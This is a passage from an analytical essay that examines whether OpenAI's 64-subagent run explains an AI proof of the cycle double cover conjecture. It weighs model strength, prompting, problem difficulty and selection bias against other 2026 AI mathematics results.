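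The gains from trying again were also modest. The first run of the cheap design failed on 338 challenges, and four more runs solved only 24 of those, or 7%. The cycle double cover conjecture might have been like those 24, which took more than one attempt, or it might have been a problem that most single runs would solve.

A different benchmark gives some idea of how much time parallel attempts save. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports repeated attempts by AI systems to resolve open conjectures of Erdős. All six completed attempts on one of them, number 74, found a disproof. They took 5, 6, 8, 12, 15 and 19 hours, an average of nearly 11. Running all six at once and stopping at the first success would have taken 5 hours, about half the average time for a single attempt. The attempts didn't follow a common protocol, so some of the variation in time may come from how people set them up.

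Neither study recorded what each agent contributed to a discovery, but Anthropic has recorded this for one of its own results. Its *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was then open. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function connected to the prime numbers all lie on one line. Claude didn't prove it, but proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%.

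Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. After the staff member told it to try again, it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents. Two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the first draft of the paper.

The large team may have helped, because only two of the 45 agents that looked for ideas developed the ones that mattered. If each of the 45 had the same chance, a team of four searchers would have included at least one of those two only about 17% of the time. But the agent in charge may have picked the two to develop an approach that already looked promising, in which case it could have given a much smaller team the same assignment. The failure of the first 650 ideas also suggests that trying many ideas wasn't enough by itself. The second attempt went deeper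 into each idea, and the staff member kept sending encouragement, so we can't credit the improvement to the subagents alone.

### A stronger model

The simplest alternative explanation is that Sol was better at mathematics than earlier models. The proof came out the day after Sol did, and OpenAI claimed that Sol outperformed previous models while using fewer tokens.

Two proofs in quantum cryptography support this explanation. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that researchers used Sol Ultra to show that an efficient form of unclonable encryption exists without extra assumptions. Unclonable encryption prevents anyone from splitting an encrypted message into two copies that can both be read once the key is known. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had failed to solve the problem a couple of years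 earlier. This time Ragavan had Ultra work in two-hour stretches, checking its progress after each and redirecting it when necessary. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at the University of California, used a custom system designed to help models propose and criticise solutions.

They submitted their papers 3 hours and 18 minutes apart. Since both methods worked soon after Sol's release, the model they shared probably mattered more than how each organised its work. But people who tried the same problem with Sol and failed wouldn't have made the news, which weakens this evidence. The two successes also don't show that one agent would have been enough, because Ultra runs four by default and the custom system had its own way of generating criticism.

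A stronger model can also make extra agents more useful. Suppose that one agent running on an older model had a 0.01% chance of proving the conjecture. Sixty-four independent agents would have had a 0.6% chance. If Sol raised the chance for one agent to 2%, 64 agents would have a 73% chance. In this example, a good chance of a proof requires both the new model and the large team, so it makes little sense to ask which one explains the success.

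### Persistence

The Decoder quotes Bloom's guess that people missed the proof because they gave up when "the natural labelling" failed, whereas an AI "does not get discouraged". Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a similar point about the unit distance result in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, saying that AIs can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians".

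Bloom doesn't specify the natural labelling, but it's easy to find versions of the argument that nearly work. The proof gives each edge a pair of vectors that add up to its flow value f, and the simplest such pair is {0, f}. At a vertex with flow values x, y and z, the vector 0 appears in three pairs instead of two, so these pairs don't give a cover. Someone who fixed this by using triangles might next try vectors with more than three bits, find graphs for which the equations have no solution, and reasonably conclude that the approach was hopeless.

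If Bloom is right, the proof is a success for inference-time compute, because trying variations is a way to use it. But one agent can try variations one after another, so the 64 subagents have no special role in his account. His account also doesn't require any agent to persist for more than an hour, because the run ended within that time.

Telling the model not to give up may be necessary, but the model also has to be capable of finding the proof. GPT-5.5 Pro received a similar instruction in First Proof's June round and still failed on the geometry problem. Scientific American's explanation, that all it took to get the proof was "telling the artificial intelligence not to give up", is therefore incomplete.

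The instructions could also have helped by overriding the model's default way of searching. In an online discussion that included mNovak, one reader suggested that models don't search this broadly by default because it takes longer and a decent answer is good enough for most problems. An open conjecture needs a complete proof, so a broader search might be worth the extra time. This is only a guess, but it would explain why OpenAI wrote such a long prompt for a model it had advertised as efficient.

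### Being told that the conjecture is true

In one sentence of the prompt, OpenAI told the model to assume that a proof exists, so no agent had to spend time looking for a counterexample. If half of the agents would otherwise have done so, the instruction could have helped as much as adding 32 agents. If each agent looking for a proof had a 2% chance of finding one, going from 32 such agents to 64 would raise the chance of at least one proof from 48% to 73%.

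This advantage may have taken extra compute, because OpenAI didn't know beforehand that the conjecture was true. A reader in the same discussion wondered whether the company had run two sessions in parallel, one looking for a proof and the other for a counterexample. If it did, the total compute for the result should include the second session.

The same instruction would have been harmful for Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians generally believed but which turned out to be false.

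### Known ideas and an easier problem

The agents could also draw on earlier work, such as the 1983 theorem on covering every edge four times. Several other AI results of 2026 depend on existing ideas too. Claude's result on the Riemann hypothesis combined a recent series of papers with one from 2000. In the cryptography case, Ananth realised just before posting the paper that Sol's first proposed scheme was essentially one that Anne Broadbent and several collaborators had published earlier that year, though the proof that the scheme was secure in the stronger sense was new.

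Earlier work helps explain why a proof was within reach, but not why it came in July 2026, because the relevant theorems had been in print for decades and earlier models could have learned them too.

The conjecture may also have been much easier than people thought. Bloom says this conjecture and the unit distance conjecture both "turned out to be much easier than expected". Sutherland told Scientific American that models will probably keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. Alon called the result "yet another impressive example" of how AI is changing mathematics. None of the three attributes the success to the number of agents.

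Repeated trials show that an open problem can still be easy for a model. The six disproofs out of six for Erdős's conjecture number 74 are one example, and the sum-product conjecture is another. It concerns how large a set of numbers must become when its members are added or multiplied together. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports that an agent found a correct disproof in seven of eight independent trials. In the eighth, the agent gave an incomplete argument and didn't present it as finished.

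If one agent had a 7/8 chance of proving the cycle double cover conjecture, four independent agents would all fail only once in 4,096 tries, and the other 60 would add almost nothing. The proof's length is compatible with this, since one agent can easily write three pages. But a short proof can still be hard to find, and half a century of failed attempts suggests that this one was hard for people. Different things may be difficult for models and people, so those failures are only weak evidence about how many agents were needed.

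A capable new model and a problem easier than its reputation suggested seem to explain the success better than the size of the subagent team does, mainly because those two factors could also explain many results that didn't involve a large team.

### How other 2026 results came about

The last premise is that other open problems also need many agents. The table compares the cycle double cover run with other results on open problems in 2026.

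| Result | Model | How the work was done |
|---|---|---|
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | Unreleased OpenAI model | A general-purpose model, with no added system for searching through proof strategies |
| Proof of the cycle double cover conjecture | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 64 subagents in just under an hour |
| Counterexample to the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, about sending flows through a network | GPT-5.6 Pro | A short conversation |
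| Unclonable encryption, Ragavan | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Two-hour stretches with human redirection |
| Unclonable encryption, Ananth and Sahai | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | A custom system for proposing and criticising solutions |
| Ten results that OpenAI released in August | Internal version of Astra | Tokens worth roughly $2,000 in total |
| Bound on the zeros related to the Riemann hypothesis | Unreleased version of Claude | 650 failed ideas, then about 60 subagents for a day and a half |
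| Results that OpenAI released in October | Unreleased OpenAI model | Mostly a single prompt for each problem |

The unit distance result is the clearest evidence against the premise. It settled a famous problem that had been open for nearly 80 years, and OpenAI says the model wasn't "scaffolded to search through proof strategies". A short conversation was also enough to find the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans counterexample.

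The August results suggest that a better model can reduce the compute needed. OpenAI reported a cost of $2,000 for the ten solutions, or about $200 each. Willison read the figure as the cost per problem, but OpenAI's wording refers to the total. If so, the average August result cost less than the estimated $346 for an hour of output from 64 busy agents, each generating 50 tokens a second. OpenAI says these problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It hasn't disclosed whether several agents worked on each one.

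The October release is by far the largest. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, reports that the manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Those attempts may each have used several agents, since the cycle double cover run used 64 with just one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used as much compute as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. We can't convert this directly into agent-hours on Sol, because Pro may use more compute in an hour than one agent does.

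Other cases suggest that some problems need much more work than the cycle double cover conjecture did. According to Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to reach a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Abramov (2026), in *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway’s Conjecture*, describes spending a month of free time and a large number of tokens on a Lean proof of a 50-year-old conjecture about an exotic number system. Neither case shows that many agents have to do the work in parallel.

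Organising agents may matter more when the proof is long. Donald Knuth asked whether the directed edges of a three-dimensional grid whose opposite sides are joined can be split into three round trips that each visit every point once. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex found a complicated construction for grids with an even number of points along each side, and GPT-5.4 Pro later helped complete the proof. A multi-agent search then found a much simpler construction and verified it by computer for sides of up to 2,000 points. To prove that it always works, the Stellar Colosseum system wrote a 46-page draft, organised around a record of which steps depend on which. It also wrote a 75-page draft for a second construction. Both drafts are much too long for a model to write in one answer, whereas the cycle double cover proof easily fits in one.

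So the last premise is false as a general claim. Bloom expects AI to solve more conjectures that need only "existing, well-developed, theory, plus a lot of patience and belief", but he thinks that these are probably a small proportion of open problems and that nobody knows in advance which they are. Giving 64 agents a problem that needs a new theory may cost more without producing anything.

### Counting the failures

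Suppose a company gives 200 famous conjectures to a system that has a 1% chance of proving each of them. The system will prove at least one with probability 0.87. We can therefore learn very little about the success rate from a published success unless the company also reports its failures.

Costs are misleading for the same reason. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the listed successes on two conjectures cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Including failures, the project spent over $220,000 to get five resolutions, or more than $44,000 for each. Reporting only the cost of a successful attempt on either conjecture would have understated the average cost of a resolution by a factor of at least 30. OpenAI's $2,000 figure for its August results has the same problem, because it covers only the tokens needed to find the ten solutions. Willison noted at the time that OpenAI didn't disclose how much it had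 spent on problems the model failed to solve.

OpenAI became more open about this in October, when it published statistics on how many problems it had attempted. It had first consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about how to release its results. The 372 problems with results are about 9% of the 4,000 attempted, and some of those results are partial. OpenAI hasn't released a similar figure for the cycle double cover run.

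Even a success rate with all the failures included depends on who chose the problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose 100 problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, avoiding the most famous ones. The main analysis left out problems that people had already solved and some that the study had worded badly. The model succeeded on 9 of the remaining 87, or about 10%. This is close to the October rate, but probably by coincidence, since the two sets of problems were so different.

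Jenne and colleagues avoided this bias by sampling conjectures at random from recent papers. They also found that the proposed solutions varied greatly in their mathematical contribution. In a third pass, GPT-6 Astra Pro worked from the earlier attempts on the conjectures that the two Sol models had failed to resolve, and its counterexamples typically needed more involved arguments. A success rate counts a trivial counterexample and a proof of a famous conjecture equally, so it has to be read alongside the difficulty of the problems. *OEIS Open* (2026) addresses part of this by giving models a fixed budget for each conjecture about integer sequences and reporting solve rates by how much attention each sequence has received in the literature.

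Selection could also have affected which set-up OpenAI announced. Scientific American reports that the company timed the proof to Sol's public release, and ultra was one of the main new features. If OpenAI had one proof from a single agent and another from 64, it would have had a commercial reason to announce the second. There's no evidence that this happened, but because it could have, the prominence of the 64 subagents in the announcement isn't evidence that they were needed.

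Even if OpenAI ran the prompt only once, a single success would leave the success rate very uncertain, because a system that works only 5% of the time can succeed on its first try. Seven successes in eight trials on the sum-product conjecture also leave a wide range for the true rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to nearly 100%. To find out what the 64 subagents added, OpenAI would have to count the failures of single agents as well as those of large teams.
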